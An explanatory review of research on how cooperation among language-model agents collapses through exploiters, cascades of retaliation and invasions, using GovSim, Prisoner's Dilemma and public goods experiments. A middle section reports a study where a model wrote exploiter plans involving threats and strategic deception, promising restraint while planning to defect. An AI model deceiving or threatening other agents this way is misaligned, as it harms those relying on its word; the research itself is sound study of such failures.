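# Defection cascades and exploiter invasions among cooperative language-model agents

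## What are defection cascades and invasions by exploiters?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions over many steps, often on behalf of a user. When several agents share a resource, or meet repeatedly with something to gain from each other, each has to choose between holding back, which helps the group, and taking what it can, which helps only itself. Game theorists call this a social dilemma and the two choices cooperation and defection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everybody when too many of them use it heavily. It also cites a real case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them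 offline.

A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates as long as enough of the others have cooperated. A group of conditional cooperators can do well for a long time and still collapse because of a single exploiter, an agent that takes more than the cooperative share, or contributes less, whatever the others do. In a defection cascade, the exploiter's defection may lead other agents to defect, and their defections lead still others to defect. In an invasion, an exploitative strategy spreads through a population because it earns more and other agents copy it. In direct depletion, the exploiter takes so much that a shared resource runs out, even though everyone else behaves as before. All three can lead to the same collapse, but they need different remedies. For example, removing the exploiter stops direct depletion but may not stop a cascade that is already running.

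### The games

Most of the research uses a few simple games. The oldest is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Rand Corporation mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried it out on a pair of colleagues in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns at exploiting each other averages 2.5 points each, which is also less than 3. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, used these payoffs for a population of 104 language-model agents.

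The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose five players have one point each and can keep it or put it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all five. Everyone ends with 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributed point returns only 0.4 to its owner, so a lone free-rider among four contributors ends with 2.6 points while they get 1.6. The dilemma exists only if the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and above the number of players, a contributed point returns more than one point to its owner.

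Retaliation hurts more players in the public goods game than in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, which matters a good deal for cascades. A player who responds to a defection by no longer contributing hurts everybody, including those who have contributed all along, rather than just the defector.

In a common-pool resource game, players harvest from a stock, such as a fishery or a forest, and what they leave behind regrows. Past harvests therefore affect later rounds through the size of the stock as well as through the players' records. GovSim is a game of this type for language-model agents. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a restrained player in a group of five takes a tenth of the current stock each round and an intensive harvester takes a fifth. Five restrained players leave half the stock, which grows back to its maximum before the next round, whereas five intensive harvesters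 take all of it, so it never regrows.

### Strategies that respond to defection

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's move in every situation that can arise in the game. The simplest exploiter follows *always defect*, which ignores all previous moves. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move, so it answers each defection with one defection and returns to cooperation once the other player does. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It is the standard example of an unforgiving strategy, one that, after some defection, never cooperates again. A player can follow grim trigger by remembering only the previous round and cooperating only if both players cooperated in it.

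Cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, or two grim-trigger players, can break down without an exploiter. Researchers often add noise to a game, which is a chance that an agent makes the opposite of its intended move. One such slip between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of alternating defections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their average in a long game falls to 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Two grim-trigger players fall into mutual defection after the same slip.

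For groups, the natural counterpart of these strategies is a threshold rule. Willis and colleagues define CC(m) as the rule of cooperating in the first round, then cooperating only if at least m opponents cooperated in the previous round. In a group of five, a CC(4) player defects after any opponent defects, while a CC(1) player keeps cooperating with up to three defectors. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) analyses the same family of rules, with unconditional cooperation at one end and unconditional defection at the other. Threshold rules are forgiving in that a player returns to cooperation as soon as enough opponents cooperate. But if every member of a group defects in the same round, and there is no noise and no unconditional cooperator, they all keep defecting because each cooperates only after others have.

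Researchers can measure conditional cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to cooperate given how many of its neighbours cooperated in the previous round, with separate estimates for agents that had just cooperated and agents that had just defected. Willis and colleagues ran strategies written by language models through every possible history of opponents' cooperation in a four-player, seven-round game. When the models were instructed to serve the group in the public goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies were on average closest to CC(3), while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to CC(1). A player that followed CC(3) exactly would defect after one other member of the group of four defected, while a CC(1) player would tolerate two defectors. So even models with the same cooperative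 instructions may differ a lot in how easily a cascade starts among them.

### Known and uncertain endings

Everything above assumes that players meet again. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models nearly always defect when they play a dilemma only once. Repetition makes defection less attractive because other players can respond to it, but how much less depends on what the players know about the end of the game.

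Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten they have no future rounds to consider, so each defects, as in a single game. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can change round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People do not follow it that far. In long games with a fixed end, they behave much as they do in games without one until the last few rounds. In public goods experiments with people, however, cooperation typically starts fairly high and declines over the rounds, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recounts.

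The final step of the argument appears in language models' play. Willis and colleagues told models the number of rounds, and the strategies written under selfish instructions almost always defected in the last one. *SODE* (2026) tests whether defection spreads to earlier rounds. In each episode, every pair in its five-agent society plays a ten-round match. The paper measures the round in which an agent first defects and whether that round moves earlier from one episode to the next.

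Cascades are harder to identify when agents know which round will be the last. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for instance, groups of three play a public goods game for ten rounds, with the length announced in advance. If all three agents defect in the last two rounds of such a game, they may be reacting to the approaching end rather than to each other.

The usual solution is to make the end uncertain by having the game continue after each round with a fixed probability, δ. Against a grim-trigger opponent, steady cooperation then earns 3 points a round, whereas defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that. The expected totals are 3/(1 − δ) and 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Tit-for-tat is a little easier to exploit because a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, so δ has to be at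 least two thirds. These conditions make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because defecting is still the best reply if everyone else always defects.

Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives an average of five rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99, which has much the same mathematical effect as a game of about a hundred rounds. When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' cooperation barely changed. This is only weak evidence that the models pay little attention to the odds of meeting again, because every value tested was already above one half, the minimum that grim trigger and tit-for-tat require with that experiment's payoffs.

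### How a language model plays

Researchers put language models into these games in two ways. In the more common design, the model chooses each move afresh. Before each round it receives a prompt with the rules, the round number and a written record of earlier rounds, and it responds with a move. Chen and colleagues stress the difference from older computer simulations, where the researcher specifies an agent's attitude as a number and a formula for updating it. A language-model agent has no such number or formula. Its move is sampled from the model's possible responses to a prompt containing a persona, a memory, the task and anything received from other agents. The same history can produce different moves, so a researcher can infer the agent's strategy only from many moves.

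In the other design, the model writes a strategy once, before the game. Willis and colleagues asked each model for a strategy in plain language and then had the same model translate it into a short computer program, which played the whole game with no further calls to the model. Anyone can read the program beforehand. A representative selfish strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini is unforgiving, defecting permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the opponents cooperated. A representative group-minded strategy from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also defects when too few others have cooperated, but in each later round except the last, it has an even chance of returning to cooperation. Results from this design describe a policy the model chose in advance, which may not match what the same model would do when provoked during a game.

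The literature describes such behaviour with words like "retaliation" and "grievance". Retaliation here means defecting in response to another agent's defection, and a grievance is a passage in an agent's written output that gives a past defection as a reason for acting. Neither word implies that the agents have feelings. The models also use this vocabulary. In an experiment in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), one agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection", inferred that the opponent was patient, and defected again.

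### Telling depletion, cascade and invasion apart

Suppose five agents play the common-pool game described above, starting with a full stock, and agent 5 always defects. If the other four cooperate unconditionally, the only damage is what agent 5 takes. Under the rules of Willis and colleagues, the stock then shrinks for a while and settles at 62.5% of its ceiling. This is direct depletion, and here it makes the group poorer without ruining it. Two such exploiters among the five would ruin it, because the stock would lose more than a tenth of its value every round and only about 14% would be left after ten rounds.

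Now suppose the other four follow threshold rules, with agent 1 using CC(1), agent 2 CC(2), agent 3 CC(3) and agent 4 CC(4). In the first round, only agent 5 defects. Agent 4 requires four cooperating opponents but had only three, so it defects in the second round. That leaves agent 3 with two cooperating opponents when it needs three, so it defects in the third round. Agent 2 defects in the fourth round and agent 1 in the fifth for the same reason.

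| Round | Stock left if only agent 5 ever defects | Agents defecting under the threshold rules | Stock left under the threshold rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 5 | 88% |
| 2 | 81% | 5, 4 | 65% |
| 3 | 76% | 5, 4, 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 73% | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 70% | all | 0% |

The exploiter behaves identically in both cases, and the stock is the same after the first round. The cascade can be identified from the other agents' moves, which change one after another, each after its opponents' cooperation has fallen below its threshold. A second sign is that the process can continue without the agent that started it. If agent 5 were removed after the third round, agents 2 and 1 would still defect in the fourth and fifth, whereas under direct depletion the stock would begin to recover. The cascade also depends on one intolerant member, since no agent would have reacted to agent 5 if agent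 4 had followed CC(3).

Chen and colleagues measure the total damage by comparing a group that contains an exploiter with one that does not. To divide that total between depletion and cascade, a researcher needs another run in which the exploiter is present and the other agents have fixed instructions to keep cooperating. Even then, it can be unclear why agents without those instructions changed their behaviour. Willis and colleagues found that the strategies models wrote for the common-pool game seemed to depend mainly on the stock level and much less on opponents' moves. Such agents may change their behaviour because the resource is running low, regardless of who depleted it. Hiding either the stock level or the opponents' moves from the agents would help to show which they were responding to.

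An invasion only becomes visible over several games. In the example with four unconditional cooperators, once the stock has settled, agent 5 harvests 12.5% of the ceiling every round and each of the others harvests 6.25%. If everyone were restrained, each agent would get 10%. If the agents compare earnings after each game and one of them adopts agent 5's strategy, the next game has two exploiters and the stock dwindles towards nothing. The exploiters still harvest twice as much as the restrained agents in every round, so the comparison keeps favouring exploitation while everyone gets poorer. This happens without any retaliation. The evidence for an invasion is that agents change strategy between games, that they switch to whatever earned more, and that a convert defects in the first round of a new game, before any opponent has provoked it. An agent following grim trigger or a threshold rule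 would start that game by cooperating.

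## Can one overharvesting agent bring down a commons by itself?

One overharvesting agent can deplete the commons by itself in some games, while in others the commons collapses only if at least one other agent also overharvests. Much of the evidence comes from GovSim, where one exploiter can be enough, and this affects how much its results can show about cascades.

### GovSim and the greedy newcomer

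*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch. The agents then see everyone's catch and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The lake collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise, the game ends after 12 months. Two other scenarios, about shepherds on a pasture and factory owners on a river, use the same mathematics.

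Most of the fifteen models failed with no exploiter present, and the smaller ones usually emptied the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, with 53.3% of its groups lasting all 12 months across the three scenarios and an average survival time of 9.3 months. Piatti and colleagues then gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into restrained harvesting before adding a fifth. The newcomer's prompt described someone who wanted to make money, did not care if the lake had no fish in the future and was willing to break rules. With this newcomer, the survival rate fell to 33.3% and the average survival time to 6.6 months.

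The averages combine scenarios with very different results. In the fishery, all five runs survived with or without the newcomer. With the newcomer, the number of surviving runs fell from one of five to none in the pasture, and from two of five to none in the river scenario. The whole decline, from eight surviving runs out of fifteen to five, therefore came from the two scenarios where GPT-4o groups already collapsed more often than not.

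There was little time for a cascade before these groups collapsed. The newcomer arrived after month three, and pasture groups lasted 4.4 months on average and river groups 3.4. The pasture groups must therefore have collapsed within a month or two of its arrival, and some river groups may have collapsed before it took anything. All agents choose their harvests simultaneously, so the residents could not respond to the newcomer's first harvest until the following month.

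In the fishery, the residents could sometimes persuade the newcomer to catch less. Piatti and colleagues plot a run in which it harvests heavily in month four and much less afterwards. They also print a conversation from a month in which the newcomer, Luke, caught 40 of the 80 tons taken. Another agent raises the danger of overfishing, and Luke says he is open to "a more balanced strategy". But by then the residents would also have to cut back to save the lake. The 20 tons left double to only 40, so if the four residents each took 10 tons again, their average that month, they would empty the lake even if Luke caught nothing.

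Two details weaken the comparison with ordinary GovSim runs. The newcomer test also changed the residents' prompts, telling them that they cared about their village and its people. And the harvest figures listed as the fishery's baseline come from GPT-4-turbo, although the newcomer test supposedly used GPT-4o. The harvests therefore can't be compared, but the survival figures still can, because the fishery survived every ordinary run with either model.

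### Replications and an accidental exploiter

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, several generations behind those in use now, so its survival rates are weak evidence about current agents. Two replications support the original benchmark, though they also used models that are now old. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model, and groups of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted the full 12 months.

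Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the newcomer test, but they added a similar one, placing a single GPT-4o-mini agent among four agents running a stronger model. The GPT-4o-mini agent is not instructed to be greedy, but it plays badly, and groups made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents empty the lake in the first month. Every run lasted 12 months when the other four agents were DeepSeek-V3, but none did when they were GPT-4-turbo, and those runs lasted 3.7 months on average.

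The stronger agents did not retaliate in either case. GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others spoke to it. The others took less than their share when this was needed to prevent a collapse. A conversation from one of the DeepSeek-V3 groups may help explain why the GPT-4-turbo groups still failed. After GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons, another agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o-mini agreed.

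That limit of 10 tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full. If the other four agents caught 10 tons each in the first month, the group took 60, and the remaining 40 tons doubled to 80. If all five then catch 10 tons each, they take 50 of the 80 tons in the second month, 50 of 60 in the third, and the last 20 in the fourth. The lake is empty even though only one agent overfished, did so once, apologised and kept its word. The group could have avoided this by catching 6 tons each in the second month, which would have left 50 tons to double back to 100. GPT-4-turbo groups lasted 3.7 months on average, which is close to four, but the average doesn't show whether they failed this way.

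### Exploiters with a script

The agents in these experiments could change their minds. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made exploitation more persistent. They ran GovSim with four agents, one of which followed a plan that set its harvest and its message for every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several candidate plans before each game, discarded those that broke the rules, chose the one with the best scores for payoff and persuasiveness, among other things, and revised it after each round. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour:

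- **Greedy exploitation:** the agent openly takes as much as it can.
- **First-mover advantage:** it moves early to leave the others little choice.
- **Threat:** it takes a large fixed amount and threatens to take everything if anyone objects.
- **Panic buying:** it takes a lot because it expects the others to do so first.
- **Strategic deception:** it promises restraint while planning to defect.
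- **Punishment:** it harms agents who break a limit, even at a cost to itself.

The survival times below are averages over all six behaviours.

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

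The first two rows are the most useful because those groups never failed without the uncooperative agent. With it, only a fifth of GPT-5-mini groups and no GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted 12 months. The Mistral 7B results can't show an exploiter's effect because those groups collapse at once even without one.

In the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini, the greedy and first-mover agents destroyed the resource fastest. Both take as much as possible from the start, so the stock is already low by the time the others notice. Threats and panic buying took somewhat longer, and deception took longer still because a deceptive agent has to look cooperative for a while. Better plans also did much more damage. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, harvests, equality and overuse into a health score, which was 100 for fully cooperative groups. A single plan that nobody had checked, scored or revised lowered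 the score to about 51, and the full procedure lowered it to 16.

The punishing agent did the least harm, but the punishment it threatens is severe. In the example plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the agent takes 6 to 8 units a round and warns that it will take 40 in every later round if anybody exceeds 8. This is a form of grim trigger, and the agent isn't an exploiter in the sense used here, because its harvest depends on what the others do. It does little damage unless another agent takes more than 8 units. After that, it takes more per round than the greedy agent, and if the other three each take 10 units, a full lake is empty after two harvests.

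The limit of 8 is also lower than what cooperative agents usually harvest. Agents in the fully cooperative GPT-4.1-mini groups averaged 10 units a month, which would have triggered the punishment immediately. If the printed plan is typical, the groups probably lasted because the other agents lowered their harvests after the warnings. That would not have prevented the punishment if the group had also included an exploiter, since one agent that ignores the limit is enough to start it.

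### How fast a stock runs out without retaliation

None of these results shows a cascade yet, because simple arithmetic predicts collapses about as fast when nobody retaliates. If a GovSim group takes a share x of the stock every month, the stock is multiplied by 2(1 − x) each month, as long as it stays under the ceiling. Suppose four of the five agents each keep taking 10% and the fifth takes 30%. Together they take 70%, so the stock is multiplied by 0.6 each month and falls from 100 to 60, 36, 21.6, 13.0, 7.8 and 4.7, dropping below 5 after six harvests.

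If the four residents halve their take to a twentieth of the stock each, the group takes exactly half and the stock stays at its current level. They have to cut further for a while if they want it to recover. But an exploiter who takes more than half the stock every month will ruin it even if everybody else takes nothing.

Retaliation speeds up the collapse. If one of the other four agents also takes 30% from the second month on, the group takes 90% a month, and the stock goes from 100 to 60, 12 and 2.4. It collapses after three harvests instead of six. Survival for five or six months therefore doesn't suggest retaliation, but it doesn't rule it out.

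We can compare the greedy agent of Kulshreshtha and colleagues more closely because its printed plan is to harvest 25 units a round for the first five rounds. The table shows the stock after each harvest, and the regrowth that follows, for a four-agent group that starts with a full lake. The other three agents start at 10 units, the average in cooperative groups.

| Harvest | Others keep taking 10 | One other agent switches to 25 from the second harvest | Others take 5 in the second harvest, then 8 |
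|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the other agents don't react, the lake is empty after four harvests. GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted 5.2 months on average over the six behaviours, and the greedy agent was among the fastest to cause a collapse, so direct depletion is enough to explain what happened. But the last column shows that the other three agents could have kept the lake going with the greedy agent still in it, by accepting one lean month and giving up a fifth of their usual catch from then on. Evidently they did not cut back enough, perhaps because they misjudged the regrowth, failed to agree on a lower limit, or refused to give up fish to an agent that was openly exploiting them. Only the last of these reasons involves a grievance, and we can't tell from survival times which one applied.

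Kulshreshtha and colleagues measure the percentage of harvests that exceed the sustainable level, which roughly indicates how the other agents behaved. One agent in a group of four makes about a quarter of the harvests, so any rate well above 25% must include overuse by the others. The rate was 17.4% for GPT-5-mini, which gives no sign that overuse had spread. It was 34.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and 76.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. These higher rates look more like a cascade, but the sustainable level falls with the stock, so an agent that keeps catching the same amount from a shrinking lake will eventually count as overusing it without having reacted to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B groups also had a rate of 34% with no uncooperative agent.

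### A commons that survives one exploiter

GovSim leaves little room for overharvesting. The stock always doubles, however low it is, so repeatedly harvesting even slightly more than half of it eventually causes collapse. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, the stock regrows proportionally faster when it is low, and the rules limit how much one agent can take. In a group of four, a restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock and an intensive harvester takes a quarter.

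Let s be the stock as a fraction of its ceiling, and p the fraction of agents who cooperate. The harvest leaves ps/2, which is half the stock when everyone cooperates. An amount u that remains after the harvest regrows to u(3 − 2u), or to the ceiling if that is lower. The next round's stock is therefore

(ps/2)(3 − ps).

The stock stops changing when this equals s. Dividing both sides by s and rearranging gives

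s = 3/p − 2/p².

With one constant defector among four agents, p is 3/4 and the stock settles at 4/9 of the ceiling, or about 44%. With two defectors, p is 1/2 and the formula gives a negative number, so no positive stock can last. The stock shrinks by at least a quarter every round, leaving about 3% of the ceiling after ten rounds.

The dividing line is at p = 2/3, where the formula gives zero. The harvest leaves a fraction p/2 of the stock, and when the stock is very low, what remains then almost triples. A very low stock is therefore multiplied by roughly 3p/2 each round, so it grows only if more than two thirds of the agents cooperate.

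Even above that line, one exploiter among four agents eventually reduces every agent's harvest. Once the stock has settled, each cooperator harvests 5.6% of the ceiling per round and the exploiter 11.1%, compared with 12.5% each in a fully cooperative group. Over the game's 20 rounds, the exploiter still gets more than it would have under full cooperation, because its early harvests are larger. The resource survives one exploiter, but if one of the three cooperators responds by defecting as well, the cooperating fraction falls from three quarters to a half and the stock heads for zero.

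This makes the game better than GovSim for detecting a cascade. When a GovSim group with an exploiter collapses, the exploiter may have caused the collapse alone, but if a group of four with one constant defector runs its stock down to almost nothing in this game, at least one other agent must have defected too. The decline is also slow enough that the stock recovers if the retaliator returns to cooperation, though it grows by at most an eighth per round while the exploiter is still present.

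### Removing the stock without the exploiter

Even when the other agents start to take more, they may be responding to the stock level rather than to the exploiter, as the strategies in Willis and colleagues' game mostly seemed to do. Separating these explanations would require a control that neither Piatti and colleagues nor Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran.

The researcher would first run a group with an exploiter and record how much it takes each month. A second run would use the same residents without the exploiter, and the simulation would remove the recorded amounts from the stock and attribute the losses to disease or bad weather. The residents would lose the same amount to something outside their control in both runs, but only in the first could they blame another agent. If they harvest the same share of the stock in both, they are responding to scarcity. If they take more when there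 is an exploiter, the difference is a reaction to it. They might also take less, perhaps because they can negotiate with the exploiter. Piatti and colleagues mention a sudden fall in the resource as a subject for future work.

Two experiments from 2026 show that scarcity can lead to overuse without an exploiter. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model act as households sharing an energy reserve that renews itself. The households produce electricity by day, but at night they need more than they have produced. The researchers instructed each agent to maintain its own supply and warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce later capacity for everybody. The agents could not communicate or see what the others drew. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3, with ten 24-round runs per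 model in each condition.

The researchers kept the agents' demand the same and varied how fast the reserve renewed. When demand was 80% or 100% of the maximum renewal, the reserve stayed at, very near or above the level where it renews fastest. At 110%, groups of all three models drew it below that level, and at 120% they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus, and the researchers calculated a common policy that sustained the reserve in every condition. More reasoning effort substantially reduced the overuse for Gemini but did not help the other two models.

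Retaliation against a particular agent can't explain these results, since no agent could see how much each of the others had taken. An agent could still have guessed from the falling reserve that others were taking too much and decided to take more itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews and failure to coordinate as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate them.

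The threshold suggests how an exploiter could trigger overuse without provoking anyone. In the most abundant condition, the reserve can renew by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, and the four agents need 11. An outsider who took more than the remaining 2.75 every round would leave them with less renewal than they need, much as in the scarce conditions. They might then overuse what is left for the same reasons they did in those conditions. To an observer, this would look like a cascade, because one agent would overharvest first and the others would follow.

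Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closer to the missing control because it uses GovSim's fishery and lets the agents talk. Five agents share a lake whose capacity either stays at 100 or declines to 65 over the game, and none is instructed to exploit it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. When agents had no power to pass binding rules, 72.5% of groups kept the fishery going for 12 rounds with at least one agent still active if capacity was constant, and 20% did if it declined. The measure of overharvesting was 20.8 with constant capacity and 59.8 with declining capacity.

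However, the agents in this version had a strong reason to keep harvesting. Each needed seven units a round, and one that could not cover a shortfall from its savings dropped out permanently. Five agents therefore needed 35 units a round, but the shrunken lake could sustainably supply only 32.5. Ordinary GovSim has no such minimum, so its agents can cut back when the stock falls without dropping out, as the DeepSeek-V3 agents did around GPT-4o-mini. The lake's capacity also fell for Rehm's groups, whereas an exploiter removes fish without changing the capacity. A control for the newcomer test would have to drop the seven-unit requirement and remove only as many fish as the newcomer took.

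## Do language-model agents forgive a defection?

An agent that retaliates once and then cooperates again does limited damage, but one that never returns to cooperation can keep a group defecting long after the exploiter has stopped or left. Studies of language models disagree about how common such permanent retaliation is, partly because they define forgiveness differently.

### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

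The best-known result comes from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), GPT-4 played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result was the same when the researchers changed the order or the names of the options, or expressed the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

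This looks like grim trigger, but GPT-4 may have been maximizing its score. The game had a known length of ten rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium. The program also kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. The table shows what two strategies would earn over ten rounds against that program, and against a partner that also defects first but then plays tit-for-tat. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

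| Strategy | Partner cooperates from round 2 regardless | Partner plays tit-for-tat from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate once, then always defect | 45 | 13 |
| Always cooperate | 27 | 27 |

A player that never forgives earns the most against the first partner but loses more than half the points against the second. A program that always cooperates is therefore a poor test of forgiveness, because a player that ignores past moves would also defect against it.

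Akata and colleagues ran two more versions that help distinguish between these readings. In one, they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. This looks more like exploitation than a grudge, because GPT-4 defected even in the first round, when it had nothing to retaliate for.

In the other version, GPT-4 was told that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round three. This counts against the idea that GPT-4 was only maximising its points, because its incentives were the same as before. The program still cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, and the game still had a known end. The change was in the explanation for the first defection. People are also more forgiving when they know that others can make mistakes. But mentioning mistakes may also have hinted to GPT-4 that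 it ought to forgive, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

The researchers also set GPT-4's temperature to zero, which makes it give its most likely answer nearly every time. Running the same version repeatedly therefore provides little more evidence than running it once.

### Older models that forgave

Other models of that period forgave easily. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, repeating each game 100 times. They also tested the models on the rules, the history and the running totals, and accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%.

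Fontana and colleagues call a player retaliatory if it defects immediately after an opponent's unprovoked defection, and forgiving if it cooperates again after the opponent has defected. The forgiveness score falls whenever the opponent resumes cooperating and the player keeps defecting. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were very forgiving and rarely retaliated as long as the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

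A random opponent doesn't respond to the player's moves, so here too the player earns most by defecting in every round. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lost points by forgiving, either because they were generous or because they did not see that defecting would earn more. A model that answers questions about the payoffs correctly can read the rules, but it may still fail to work out the best strategy.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) ran a tournament that put language models against a more varied set of opponents, 240 classical strategies. The models tended not to defect first, responded to defection and were generous. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds.

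### Measuring the response to a defection

The simplest way to compare models is by how likely they are to cooperate after the opponent has cooperated and after the opponent has defected. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, estimated both probabilities for 25 models from seven developers. The estimates combine ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The models were always told the number of rounds.

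Affonso sorts the models into types by how often they cooperate after cooperation and after defection. A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. Moderate and weak reciprocators respond less sharply, and an unconditional defector rarely cooperates.

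| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | moderate reciprocator |
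| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | grudge-holder |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | unconditional defector |

Newer models were often less likely to cooperate straight after a defection. The rate fell from 18.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 5.6% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.8% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT models also cooperated less after cooperation, so they became less cooperative overall. But Gemini 3 Flash cooperated much more after cooperation than its predecessor did, so the gap between its responses to cooperation and defection widened.

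The distinction between grudge-holders and strict reciprocators is much less reliable. GPT-4.1 meets the cut-offs for a grudge-holder but is labelled a strict reciprocator. The nine most capable models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so there are few defections to count. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179, so a difference of about three decisions separates a "grudge-holder" from a "strict reciprocator". The contrast between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 is better supported, because Flash cooperated after roughly 6 of 1,875 defections and Haiku after roughly 121 of 2,370.

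A more basic problem is that a low rate of cooperation after defection doesn't show a grudge. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after an opponent's defection, so these cut-offs would classify a perfect tit-for-tat player as a grudge-holder. Its behavior differs from grim trigger's only after the opponent cooperates again.

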